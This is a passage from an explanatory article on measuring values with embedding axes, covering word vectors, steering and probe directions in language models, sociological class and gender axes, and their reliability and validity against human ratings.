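# Measuring a language model's values with embedding axes: the method and its validity problems

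## What is a value axis, and what would make it a good measurement?

A value axis is a direction in a vector space that runs from one pole of a contrast to the other, such as from immoral to moral or from poor to rich. Language software represents words and texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers that act as coordinates in that space. Researchers pick a few words or texts that clearly belong at each pole, take the direction from one group to the other, and score other words or texts by how far they lie in that direction. Sociologists used such axes to study associations with class, gender and morality in large bodies of writing. Researchers now build similar directions inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure or change the values the models express.

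Any two words define an axis on which every other word can be scored, so being able to compute a score does not show that it means anything. Psychologists also measure things that nobody can observe directly, and they judge their scores by reliability and validity. The same standards apply to value axes.

### How a word becomes a vector

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

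A program can make the same guess by counting. It tallies the few words on either side of each occurrence of "cherry" in a body of text. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, so the vector for "cherry" on these three context words is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero.

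The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It tends to be larger for longer vectors, and frequent words have long vectors because they co-occur with more words. Dividing by the two lengths makes the cosine depend only on direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and -1 for opposite ones. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

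Most work on axes uses shorter vectors, typically of a few hundred numbers, which a program learns instead of counting. The best-known program, word2vec, gives each word a random vector and then goes through the text, moving each word's vector towards those of its neighbours and away from those of words drawn at random. Two words that never appear together can still end up with similar vectors if they share neighbours, as "doctor" and "lawyer" do when both occur near "office". No single number in a learned vector has a readable meaning, so anyone who wants a wealth score has to construct a direction for wealth instead of looking up a "wealth" entry.

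### Subtracting opposites

"Rich" and "poor" describe the same sorts of things, such as families and countries, so their vectors have much in common. Subtracting one from the other cancels the common part and leaves the direction in which the two words differ. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2019), which brought the technique into sociology, starts from a well-known analogy. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as one step along a gender dimension. In vectors trained on Google News, one step from poverty towards affluence leads from "hockey" to "lacrosse".

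Researchers score a word by projecting its vector onto the axis. If they first scale all vectors to length one, as Kozlowski and colleagues do, the projection is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the axis.

An invented example in two dimensions shows the procedure. Let "rich" be (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" be (-0.6, 0.8). The axis is "rich" minus "poor", or (1.4, -0.2). Let "opera" be (0.96, 0.28) and "boxing" be (0, 1). The dot product of "opera" with the axis is 0.96 × 1.4 - 0.28 × 0.2 = 1.288, and dividing by the length of the axis, 1.414, gives a score of 0.91. The same calculation gives "boxing" a score of -0.14, so "opera" falls toward the "rich" end of the axis and "boxing" is close to neutral.

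Now add a second anchor pair, "affluent" (1, 0) and "needy" (0, 1), whose difference is (1, -1). The average of the two differences is (1.2, -0.6), and the scores change:

| Axis | Opera | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| rich - poor | 0.91 | -0.14 |
| affluent - needy | 0.48 | -0.71 |
| average of both pairs | 0.73 | -0.45 |

Boxing's score has shifted from nearly neutral to clearly on the poor side, although its vector did not change. Opera scores higher than boxing on all three axes, so their order doesn't depend on which of these anchors we use, but whether boxing appears to have a class association does.

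Kozlowski and colleagues average many word pairs because they expect each pair to approximate the same underlying dimension but also to differ in unrelated ways. "Needy", for instance, can mean poor, but it can also describe a clingy friend. Averaging dilutes an unrelated difference found in only one pair, but not one that all the pairs share. If every word at the rich pole is also the more formal word in its pair, the average axis runs partly from informal to formal.

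### Directions inside a language model

Word2vec assigns one vector to each word, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) likens these starting vectors to the older word vectors and calls them in effect the model's lexicon. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector.

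The running total at a given layer is the token's hidden state, which Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that layer. In their three models, each hidden state has several thousand entries. To represent a whole text, they use the hidden state of its last token, which can carry information from everything before it. After the final layer, the model turns that token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

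To compute a *difference-in-means direction*, researchers take two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest, average the hidden states within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The texts often come as contrast pairs. For example, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses pairs in which the same multiple-choice question is followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait in one text and the letter of the answer that doesn't in the other.

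A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total separates texts that have a property from texts that lack it. The weights form a vector with as many entries as the hidden state, so a probe also defines a direction.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the model's hidden states while it generates text, replacing $h$ with $h + v$. Later layers compute with the shifted values, which changes the output. Any direction used this way is a steering vector, however it was computed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) builds steering vectors from differences in means, from probe weights, and from the first principal component of the pair differences, which is the direction along which those differences vary most.

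With contrast pairs, the difference in means equals the average of the pair differences, which is the formula for the affluence axis with texts in place of words. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) justifies averaging on the same grounds, that it washes out variation unrelated to the behaviour. As with anchor words, whatever differs consistently between the two sets of texts remains. Im and Li prove that adding the mean difference to every negative example brings the examples closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. The proof concerns distances between hidden states and doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour. But in their multiple-choice tests on a small Llama chat model, this vector steered better than the principal-component and classifier directions on all seven behaviours.

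Probe weights and differences in means can point in quite different directions even when they come from the same texts. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by one unit on each of two independent dimensions, and both kinds of statement have a variance of 9 on the first dimension and 1 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance on that dimension, which gives (1/9, 1), because the noisy dimension helps little in telling the statements apart. The two directions are about 39 degrees apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows something similar in real models, where positive and negative examples overlap heavily along the difference-in-means line but a linear classifier still separates them fairly well.

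Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a variance-adjusted probe to the plain difference in means. They tested how well each direction detected and steered truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models. In every model, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it, and directions nearer the difference in means worked better for steering. Calling something a model's "truthfulness direction" is therefore an incomplete description unless we also know how it was obtained and for what use.

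### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when incidental choices change. A bathroom scale should show the same weight on tiles as on floorboards. The incidental choices for an axis include its anchor words, and the boxing score above fails this test. Reliability is necessary but easy to achieve without measuring anything, since a scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same reading every time.

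A measurement is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. One of several kinds of evidence for this is *convergent validity*, or agreement with other measurements of the same thing, as when the step count on a fitness watch matches a count by hand. Researchers usually check this for a word axis by asking people to rate the same words and correlating the ratings with the words' projections onto the axis.

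A measurement has *discriminant validity* if it does not pick up things it is not meant to capture. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems lacks it, because slow readers lose marks for their reading rather than their mathematics. Discriminant validity is easy to overlook when convergent evidence looks good. People tend to like what they consider moral, so an axis labelled "morality" that really ranked words by pleasantness would still agree fairly well with human ratings of morality. Only a comparison with ratings of pleasantness would expose the problem. Psychological theory can supply such comparisons for a whole set of values at once. The Schwartz value circle, for example, shows which values should be close together and which should oppose each other.

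A measurement has *predictive validity* if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to build it. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if its scores predict first-year grades. An honesty direction built from true and false statements about geography would have it if scores along that direction predicted when a model will mislead a customer.

### The semantic differential

Psychologists placed words on scales between opposites long before computers could learn vectors from text, and their results show how these standards apply to this kind of measurement. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) called their technique the semantic differential. A person rates a concept, such as TORNADO, on a seven-step scale between two opposed adjectives, such as rough and smooth. This led to the idea that a word's meaning could be a point in space, which Jurafsky and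 Martin regard as the first expression of later vector models.

In the main study, 100 psychology students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales. The researchers applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for the correlations among many scales. The three main dimensions were evaluation (scales like good-bad and beautiful-ugly), potency (strong-weak and large-small) and activity (fast-slow and active-passive). Together they accounted for almost half of the total variance in the ratings. Evaluation alone made up nearly 70 per cent of the variance that the analysis extracted.

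The share of the total that the three factors explain depends heavily on which scales are included, and the figures do not support the claim, sometimes made in later summaries, that meaning has three dimensions. For the main study, the researchers had asked about 200 students for the first adjective that came to mind after each of 40 nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent answers were evaluative. With so many versions of good-bad among the scales, a large evaluation factor was likely. For a later study, they drew 289 adjective pairs from *Roget's Thesaurus* and cut them to 76, largely by removing near-duplicates. The same three factors were again the largest, but they explained much less of the total. *The Measurement of Meaning* attributes the drop to the sampling.

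The group also checked the factors without using concepts. They showed 40 new students two pairs of adjectives at a time and asked which word of one pair went best with a given word of the other, such as whether "sharp" goes with "relaxed" or "tense". Across the 50 scales, the evaluation factor from this task correlated at 0.97 with the original one, while activity reached 0.68 and potency only 0.45. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the researchers deliberately rotated the second solution to resemble the first. They acknowledged this but argued that no rotation could have matched the two if the scales had been unrelated. That argument is reasonable for evaluation, but the convergent evidence for potency is modest. Over the following decade, Osgood's team strengthened the case for all three factors by finding them in about twenty language communities.

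In *Interpersonal Verbs and Interpersonal Behavior*, Osgood (1968) warned against reading too much into the three factors, which "obviously do not provide a sufficient characterization of meaning." "Nurse" and "sincere" have nearly identical scores on all three, but one can't replace the other in a sentence. The factors capture affective meaning, the feeling a word carries. Kozlowski and colleagues report that Osgood drew the same conclusion in 1969, adding that the technique systematically misses the more denotative side of meaning, what a word refers to.

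Osgood attributed the gap to the procedure, which required every participant to rate every concept on every scale. "Hot-cold" applies literally to FIRE but not to DEFEAT, so participants had to rate DEFEAT by metaphor. Such metaphors are based on feeling, so over a large set of concepts "hot-cold" came to measure activity and "sweet-sour" came to measure good and bad. The words at the ends of each scale no longer described what it measured. An embedding axis also scores every word, including those to which its contrast does not apply.

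Osgood's colleague Jorma Kuusinen partly solved this by statistically removing the influence of the three factors and analysing what remained. When Osgood's team did this with American ratings of 100 concepts, "hot-cold" lined up with "burning-freezing" and, more weakly, with "dry-wet", so the ratings did contain the literal sense, but the affective sense had obscured it. But the new factors bore little resemblance to the distinctions lexicographers use, such as animate and inanimate, and Osgood concluded that the procedure was still not general enough to discover them.

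## How did sociologists derive class, gender and morality axes, and did the axes match human ratings?

Sociologists adopted a technique that computer scientists had developed to find prejudice in word vectors. *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) extracted a gender direction from words such as "he" and "she". Occupations fell along it much as stereotypes would predict, and the team tried to remove the stereotypes from the vectors. *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared word vectors with results from the Implicit Association Test, which infers unconscious associations from how quickly people sort words into categories. Both the vectors and the test results linked science with men more than with women. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of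 Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tracked such stereotypes over a century of text.

Kozlowski and colleagues built on this work but did not want to remove biases from the vectors. In their models, "criminal" falls on the poor side of an affluence axis and "scientist" on the masculine side of a gender axis. Researchers need such scores, even offensive ones, to study what a society associates with poverty or masculinity. Kozlowski and colleagues also wanted to measure associations that few people would call a bias, such as the one between opera and wealth.

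### Building seven axes

The team chose its axes from sociological theory. Five represent aspects of class: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education, and cultivation (refined taste and manners). They added morality and gender because sociologists have long argued that both are closely tied to class. Early in the project, they had tried to let the data choose by searching a digital dictionary for the pair of antonyms that explained the most variance across the whole vocabulary, but the search selected "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal".

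They collected anchor pairs from five thesauri, three modern ones and two published in 1903 and 1912. Written as a formula, the average of the pair differences is:

$$a = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p_1,\,p_2)\in P}(p_1 - p_2)$$

Here $P$ is the set of anchor pairs, $|P|$ is the number of pairs, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vectors of the two words in a pair.

| Axis | Some of its anchor pairs |
|---|---|
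| Affluence | rich-poor, luxurious-threadbare, solvent-insolvent |
| Employment | owner-worker, employer-employee, manager-staff |
| Status | prestigious-unprestigious, honorable-dishonorable, eminent-mundane |
| Education | educated-uneducated, literate-illiterate, trained-untrained |
| Cultivation | refined-unrefined, polite-rude, civil-uncivil |
| Morality | good-evil, honest-dishonest, virtue-vice |
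| Gender | man-woman, he-she, masculine-feminine |

English has many words for being rich or poor, so the affluence list has 42 pairs, while the education list has nine. Some words appear in only part of the century, such as "penurious" in the early decades and "underprivileged" in the late ones. The team left a pair out of the axis for any decade whose text lacked it. The axis can thus reflect changes in the language, but the affluence axes of the 1900s and the 1990s are built from slightly different words.

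The text came from Google Ngrams, a collection drawn from about 6 per cent of all books ever published. It contains only short sequences of words and how often each occurred in each year. Kozlowski and colleagues used the five-word sequences, which amount to between 21 billion and 120 billion words per decade. They trained a separate word2vec model from scratch on each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s, with 300 numbers per word. The vectors for the 1950s therefore reflect only what people published in the 1950s.

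To find out how much a result depended on the particular texts, the sociologists split the corpus into 20 non-overlapping parts, trained a model on each part and repeated the measurement on each model. For example, the cosine between two axes might average 0.30 over the 20 models, with a second-lowest value of 0.25 and a second-highest of 0.34. The whole corpus is 20 times larger than each part, so its error should be smaller by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Dividing the distances between the average and those two values by 4.5 gives a 90 per cent interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.31. If a word occurs rarely, or in very different contexts, its position varies more between the models and its interval is wide. But all 20 models use the same anchor pairs, so the interval doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of anchors.

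### What an angle between two axes means

Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the axes with one another by taking the cosine of the angle between them. If the affluence and education axes point in similar directions, words that score as educated will tend to score as rich too. If the axes are at 90 degrees, a word's education score is little help in predicting its affluence score. Beyond 90 degrees, words that score as educated will tend to score as poor.

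The cosine between two axes equals the correlation between words' scores on them only if the word vectors spread out equally in all directions, which real ones don't. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also correlated the scores directly, and report substantively similar results.

Small cosines can still matter, because two random directions in a 300-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.06, positive or negative. The employment and status axes are 79.3 degrees apart, which is a cosine of only 0.19 but about three times that chance level. The angle doesn't show why two axes point in similar directions. For example, people may talk about educated people as rich, or the two lists of anchor words may have something in common.

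### Class over the twentieth century

The angles between the class axes changed little from the 1900s to the 1990s, despite two world wars, mass schooling and the movement of women into paid work, and their ranking stayed largely the same. Cultivation, morality and education formed a cluster. Employment was almost perpendicular to cultivation and education and pointed slightly away from morality, so bosses came out as slightly less moral than workers. Affluence and status were somewhat related to both the cluster and employment.

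Part of this pattern may come from the word lists. Seven of the nine education pairs contrast a word with the same word prefixed by "un-", and the cultivation and morality lists are full of negated words, such as "unrefined", "ungracious", "immoral" and "unholy". The employment list has none. Any direction in the vector space that separates plain words from negated ones, or praise from blame, would make the education, cultivation and morality axes more similar to each other but not to the employment axis, whatever people thought about class. This similarity would also be stable over time, because the lists hardly change. Kozlowski and colleagues' robustness checks on their anchor words concern the affluence axis, so they don't show whether the word lists contribute to the pattern.

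The education axis's association with affluence did change, from weak in the 1900s to stronger than that of any other axis by the 1990s. Kozlowski and colleagues asked whether education had become associated with wealth in its own right or only because educated people seem refined. They took the 50,000 most common words of each decade and used regression to estimate how affluence scores changed with education scores among words with the same cultivation score. In the first half of the century the relation was slightly negative, meaning that of two words with the same cultivation score, the one with the higher education score tended to score slightly lower on affluence. By the 1990s the relation was clearly positive.

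A fixed quirk of the word lists would not easily produce such a change, and US census data provide some outside evidence for it. In the census, the correlation between an occupation's average income and average years of schooling rose sharply between 1950 and 2000. When the team projected the names of the same occupations onto the two axes, the correlation between their education and affluence scores also began to rise in the 1950s. The census has no schooling data before 1940, so the comparison covers only the second half of the period.

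Affluence leaned slightly feminine throughout, although men earned and owned more. Kozlowski and colleagues explain this with Thorstein Veblen's argument that rich men displayed their wealth through the clothes and leisure of their wives and daughters. "Fragrance", "perfume", "jewels" and "gems" were among the ten nouns with the highest affluence scores in the 1900s, and all four also scored as strongly feminine. In vectors trained on sociology articles, by contrast, affluence became masculine in the second half of the century, when sociologists were writing more about gender inequality. Veblen's explanation is plausible, but the feminine lean could also come from the choice of anchor words. Many of the affluence pairs describe luxurious things ("plush", "sumptuous", "exquisite") and few describe salaries or property, so the axis may be closer to luxury than to income.

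The axes kept their positions relative to one another, but the words' positions on them changed. Words' scores in one decade usually correlated above 0.9 with their scores in the next, but the correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was between 0.6 and 0.7. At the start of the century, the words nearest the owner end of the employment axis included "lords", "governor" and "bishop"; by the end they included "speculator" and "mogul". At the worker end, "wage" and "muscle" gave way to "retirement" and "qualified". "Patient" and "expectancy" were also among the strongest worker words late in the century. Kozlowski and colleagues warn against inventing a reason for these last two, such as a growing awareness of workplace injury, and the same warning applies to some of the results that are easier to explain.

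### The check against surveys

In 2016 and 2017 the team asked 398 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales: working class to upper class, feminine to masculine, and African American to white. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names. The team then correlated the average ratings with the items' projections in three sets of word vectors. These are the correlations:

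| Source of the word vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams, 2000 to 2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the projections account for. That share is 81 per cent for gender on web pages. It is about a third at best for class, even with the full list of 42 anchor pairs, and class axes built from a single pair had an average correlation of only about 0.2. The class figures may somewhat understate how well the axis matches people's views of class, because the survey asked about working class and upper class while the anchors are about money, and a plumber can be both well paid and working class. But the team picked items that would differ widely on the three scales, and a random selection of words would probably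 have given lower correlations. The first names, for instance, came from lists of those most typical of black and of white Californians.

The race results vary the most. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that technical and scientific books contain few racial associations. Converting the Ngrams text to lower case also cut the race anchors from seven pairs to five, and "black" and "white" are also colour words. The researchers left race out of the historical study for these reasons.

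In the Google News vectors, the class axis matched human ratings much better for some kinds of items than for others. The team took every pair of items of the same kind that respondents had rated clearly differently, and checked whether the axis put the two in the same order. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. The class axis correctly ordered 96 per cent of the sports pairs and 94 per cent of the vehicle and food pairs. It did poorly on occupations, which are central to how sociologists define class, ordering only 61 per cent of those pairs correctly. The race axis correctly ordered 95 per cent of the first-name pairs but only 55 per cent of the clothing pairs, though respondents saw hardly any racial difference between garments.

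To test the historical vectors, Kozlowski and colleagues used a semantic differential survey published in 1958, in which 30 college students had rated 360 words on 20 scales. The team built 20 matching axes from text of the 1950s and scored the 349 words they could use. The axis scores correlated positively with the students' ratings on all 20 scales, and every correlation was statistically significant. Six were above 0.60, including those for good-bad, kind-cruel, beautiful-ugly and true-false. The axes did worst on scales such as rounded-angular, where the students had rated most words near the middle.

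This is good evidence that the method can recover associations from decades that can no longer be surveyed, but it covers the seven historical axes unevenly. The team compared the affluence and gender axes directly with human ratings, and the morality axis only indirectly, through good-bad and kind-cruel. They did not compare the status, education, cultivation or employment axes with ratings of those qualities. No survey asked people how closely they associate, say, education with morality, which the angles are supposed to measure. The books in Google's collection also come from what Kozlowski and colleagues call a "literary public", which left out most of the poor.

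### Body weight in the New York Times

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020), in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, used the same kind of axes to study how newspapers write about fat and thin bodies. They also treat word2vec as a rough model of how a reader might absorb a culture's attitudes from the news, because it learns all its associations from text.

They collected 103,581 New York Times articles from 1980 to 2016 that contained words such as "obese", "diet" or "fitness", and built axes for gender, morality, health and socioeconomic status. They took the morality anchors from an existing dictionary of words about purity and impurity, so "morality" means something narrower here than in the class study. They then scored 36 terms related to weight and health.

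Nearly all the words for fatness scored as feminine, immoral, unhealthy and low-status, in line with decades of qualitative research on American attitudes to weight. That research had not anticipated the differences among near-synonyms for slimness. "Slender" scored as moral, healthy and high-status, "skinny" as immoral and unhealthy, and "thin" as immoral, with no consistent position on health or status.

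Other scores make the main finding harder to interpret. "Obese" was almost as feminine as "slender", and "dieting", "overeating", "exercise" and "healthy" were also feminine. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster conclude that the whole subject of weight and health is associated with women, and that this may explain the score for "obese" as much as fatness does. "Bulimia" was the second most immoral of the 36 terms and among the lowest in status, although earlier research had found that newspapers portray people with eating disorders as victims and link anorexia with wealth. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster suggest that health problems in general appear in stories about their cost. All these words may also score low because they are unpleasant. The cosine between the health and morality axes was 0.55, which could mean that Americans moralise health or that both axes partly separate pleasant words from unpleasant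 ones.

Arseniev-Koehler and Foster tested the axes by checking whether new words fell on the correct side, and 92 to 98 per cent did. But the test words, such as "multimillionaire" and "indigent", were easy to classify. An axis can sort the clearest cases and still misplace "obese", and they did not collect human ratings of the weight terms to check this. To see whether the results depended on particular articles, they trained 25 models, each on a random 90 per cent of the collection, and called a result robust only if it held in all 25. However, any two of these samples share about nine tenths of their articles, so the models were unlikely to differ much. The main results also held in the Google News vectors, which is better evidence that they are not peculiar to one newspaper.

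### Which dimensions do well, and why

By 2020 researchers had made enough of these comparisons to see that embeddings matched human ratings much better on some dimensions than on others. Garg and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.65 with surveys for gender stereotypes but only 0.15 for ethnic ones. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) tried to explain the difference. They asked 247 people about 57 labels for people, such as "judge", "thug" and "toddler", on seventeen dimensions. These were age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, Osgood's evaluation, potency and activity, and how strongly each label brings to mind seven institutions, such as the family, medicine or politics. They added three older sets of ratings and tested twelve sets of word vectors with various anchor lists and scoring formulas.

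The average correlation over all these combinations, including some that a careful researcher would avoid, was 0.32. But the choice of method mattered less than the choice of dimension. Swapping one set of vectors for another could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, but most changes to the formula or the anchors made little difference. Associations with institutions did best on average, gender did well, and race did badly. Evaluation and potency did better than activity.

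The correlation with human ratings was higher on dimensions where people saw larger differences between the labels. This spread in the ratings accounted for most of the difference between dimensions, with a correlation of 0.91 between a dimension's spread and its performance. Kozlowski and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the 1958 data.

There is a simple statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a word's score on an axis is its true association plus some random error, and the error is independent of the association. The correlation between scores and true associations is then

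$$r = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the true associations and $\sigma_e$ is the typical size of the error. With an error of 1 and a spread of 2, the correlation is 0.89. With the same error and a spread of 0.5, it is 0.45. The axis is exactly as accurate for each word in both cases, but in the second the differences between words are too small to stand out from the error.

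The correlation therefore depends on the list of words as well as the axis. The survey's labels included "mother", "father", "brother" and "sister", which are gendered by definition, but Joseph and Morgan had removed the race question for "black", "white", "Hispanic" and "Asian" because it confused people. They acknowledge that a list of heavily racialised and ungendered labels might well have reversed the result. They also tested the vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender stereotypes. The gender direction no longer had any detectable correlation with people's beliefs about the occupations Bolukbasi's team had used (0.05), but the correlation was still 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's labels.

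The spread of the ratings may itself reflect something about society. Joseph and Morgan asked 402 other people questions such as which of four labels a mother is most likely to also have. The axes tended to best measure the dimensions that people relied on most in their answers. It makes sense that a distinction would leave clear traces in text if it matters when people decide what to call one another.

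For each label, Joseph and Morgan counted how often an axis placed it on the same side of the other labels as human raters did. Agreement averaged about 75 per cent, a figure inflated by using the best method for each dimension. The axes were close to perfect for labels at the extremes and unreliable for those in the middle. On the dimension for black Americans, "thug" and "criminal" were exactly where human raters put them, but "liberal" was misplaced, and Joseph and Morgan could not explain why. They advise social scientists that it may be safest to study only the most extreme results.

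Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested axes on more ordinary knowledge, such as the size of animals and the danger of sports. They ran 52 experiments, each with one category and one feature, and had 25 people rate the items in each. Comparing items within a category makes the test harder in one respect, because ranking whales as bigger than hats doesn't improve an axis's score.

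The median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the experiments ranged from 0.21 to 0.65. The highest correlation was 0.94, for first names rated by gender, and the lowest was -0.15, for cities rated by cost, where the axis tended very slightly to reverse the human ordering. The gender and danger axes worked in every category where the team tried them. Size worked for animals and mythical creatures, and intelligence worked for some categories but not others.

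When Grand and colleagues split the raters of each experiment into two halves, the halves typically correlated at 0.94, and experiments with less agreement did only somewhat worse, so disagreement among raters does not explain the failures. In the 32 experiments with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, and agreement among the raters fell too, so a few extreme items do not explain the significant results. Subtracting opposites was essential, since projecting onto only one pole, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", gave a median correlation of 0.06.

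Grand and colleagues suggest that an axis may fail when people seldom write about a property, or when they use many different words for it, which leaves less text for learning each word. Either explanation would help explain why the gender axis succeeded, since English marks gender with "he" or "she" in almost any passage about a particular person. English grammar does not mark how expensive a city is, and a travel writer may not mention that Zurich is expensive if readers already know it. These are guesses that Grand and colleagues did not test.

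### Correcting an axis with human ratings

If the anchors give a bad axis, human ratings might improve it. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this on the data from Grand and colleagues. They looked for a direction $f$ such that the projection of each rated word $w_i$ would match its rating $y_i$, after stretching and shifting the scale by constants $c$ and $b$. That means making this sum as small as possible:

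$$J_f = \sum_i (w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b)^2$$

Axes fitted to ratings alone did little better than chance on words left out of the fitting. Each category has at most about 50 words, while the vectors have 300 numbers or more, so some direction nearly always fits the ratings exactly. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this when they shuffled the ratings among the words and still got a perfect fit.

They therefore added a penalty that grows as $f$ turns away from the ordinary anchor axis, and included the anchor words themselves as extra data points with extreme ratings. The anchors then determine a region of the space, and the ratings adjust the direction within it. With the same kind of vectors as Grand and colleagues used, the share of word pairs in the right order rose from 64 to 80 per cent. The improvement averaged 27 percentage points in the 20 per cent of cases where the anchor axis had been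 worst, and less than 2 points in the 20 per cent where it had been best. The share rose from 46 to 78 per cent when sports were ranked by speed, but stayed at 87 per cent when first names were ranked by gender.

These figures probably exaggerate the improvement. Most of the comparisons are between a new word and a word that Erk and Apidianaki had used to fit the axis. If the fitted axis has its training words in the right order, as the ratings-only axes did, a method that used no information about the new words and put them all in the middle of the scale would get about three quarters of those comparisons right, and about 72 per cent of all comparisons. That alone would produce large gains wherever the anchor axis had been close to 50 per cent. The prediction errors suggest a smaller improvement. On ratings scaled to have a variance of 1, guessing the average every time would give a mean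 squared error of about 1, and the combined method had an error of 0.7. The combined method does seem to predict something about new words, but much less than a jump from 64 to 80 per cent suggests.

Sociologists also cannot use the correction everywhere. Nobody can survey the readers of 1905, and Kozlowski and colleagues decided against weighting their anchor pairs by modern ratings because the right weights have probably changed since then. Erk and Apidianaki add that raters have social biases. Those biases matter little for predicting what people think about the size of animals, but a researcher who fits a class or race axis to survey answers cannot then use the axis's agreement with those answers as independent evidence that it works.

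## How much do the results depend on the anchor words and the corpus?

Two teams can apply the same method to the same newspaper and get different scores for the same word. They may choose different anchor words. Training may also produce different vectors, because it uses random numbers and because any archive holds only part of what its authors wrote. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) apply the checks that psychologists use on tests. They treat retraining with new random numbers as repeating the test, swapping the words as changing the questions, and changing the scoring formula as using a second examiner.

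### Retraining on resampled documents

Word2vec's training is partly random, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Much of that difference is harmless, because one run may rotate the whole space relative to the other, which leaves every cosine unchanged. But the cosines also shift somewhat between runs, and more when the text changes.

*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) measured how much word similarities change when the training documents are reordered or resampled. It used collections of the modest size that social scientists often work with: opinions from two US federal appeals courts, the sports and music sections of the New York Times for 2000, and two Reddit forums on science and history. Antoniak and Mimno tested four training programs, including word2vec and GloVe, which learns from a table of how often words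 occur together. For each program and collection, they trained 50 models on the documents in their original order, 50 on the documents in shuffled order, and 50 on *bootstrap samples*. A bootstrap sample has as many documents as the original collection, but they are drawn at random with repeats allowed, so a typical sample lacks about 37 per cent of the original documents.

Shuffling added hardly any variation to what the programs' own randomness produced. Resampling the documents increased the variation for all four programs. These are the five words closest to "pregnancy" in three bootstrap runs of word2vec on opinions of the Ninth Circuit, the court for the US west coast:

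| Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 7 |
|---|---|---|
| viability | trimester | abdomen |
| pregnancies | surgery | tenure |
| abortion | incarceration | stepfather |
| abortions | visit | wife |
| fetus | arrival | groin |

Antoniak and Mimno list the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in each of seven such runs, and no word appears in all seven lists. A researcher might conclude that these judges associate pregnancy with abortion after seeing only the first run, or with prisons after seeing only the fifth.

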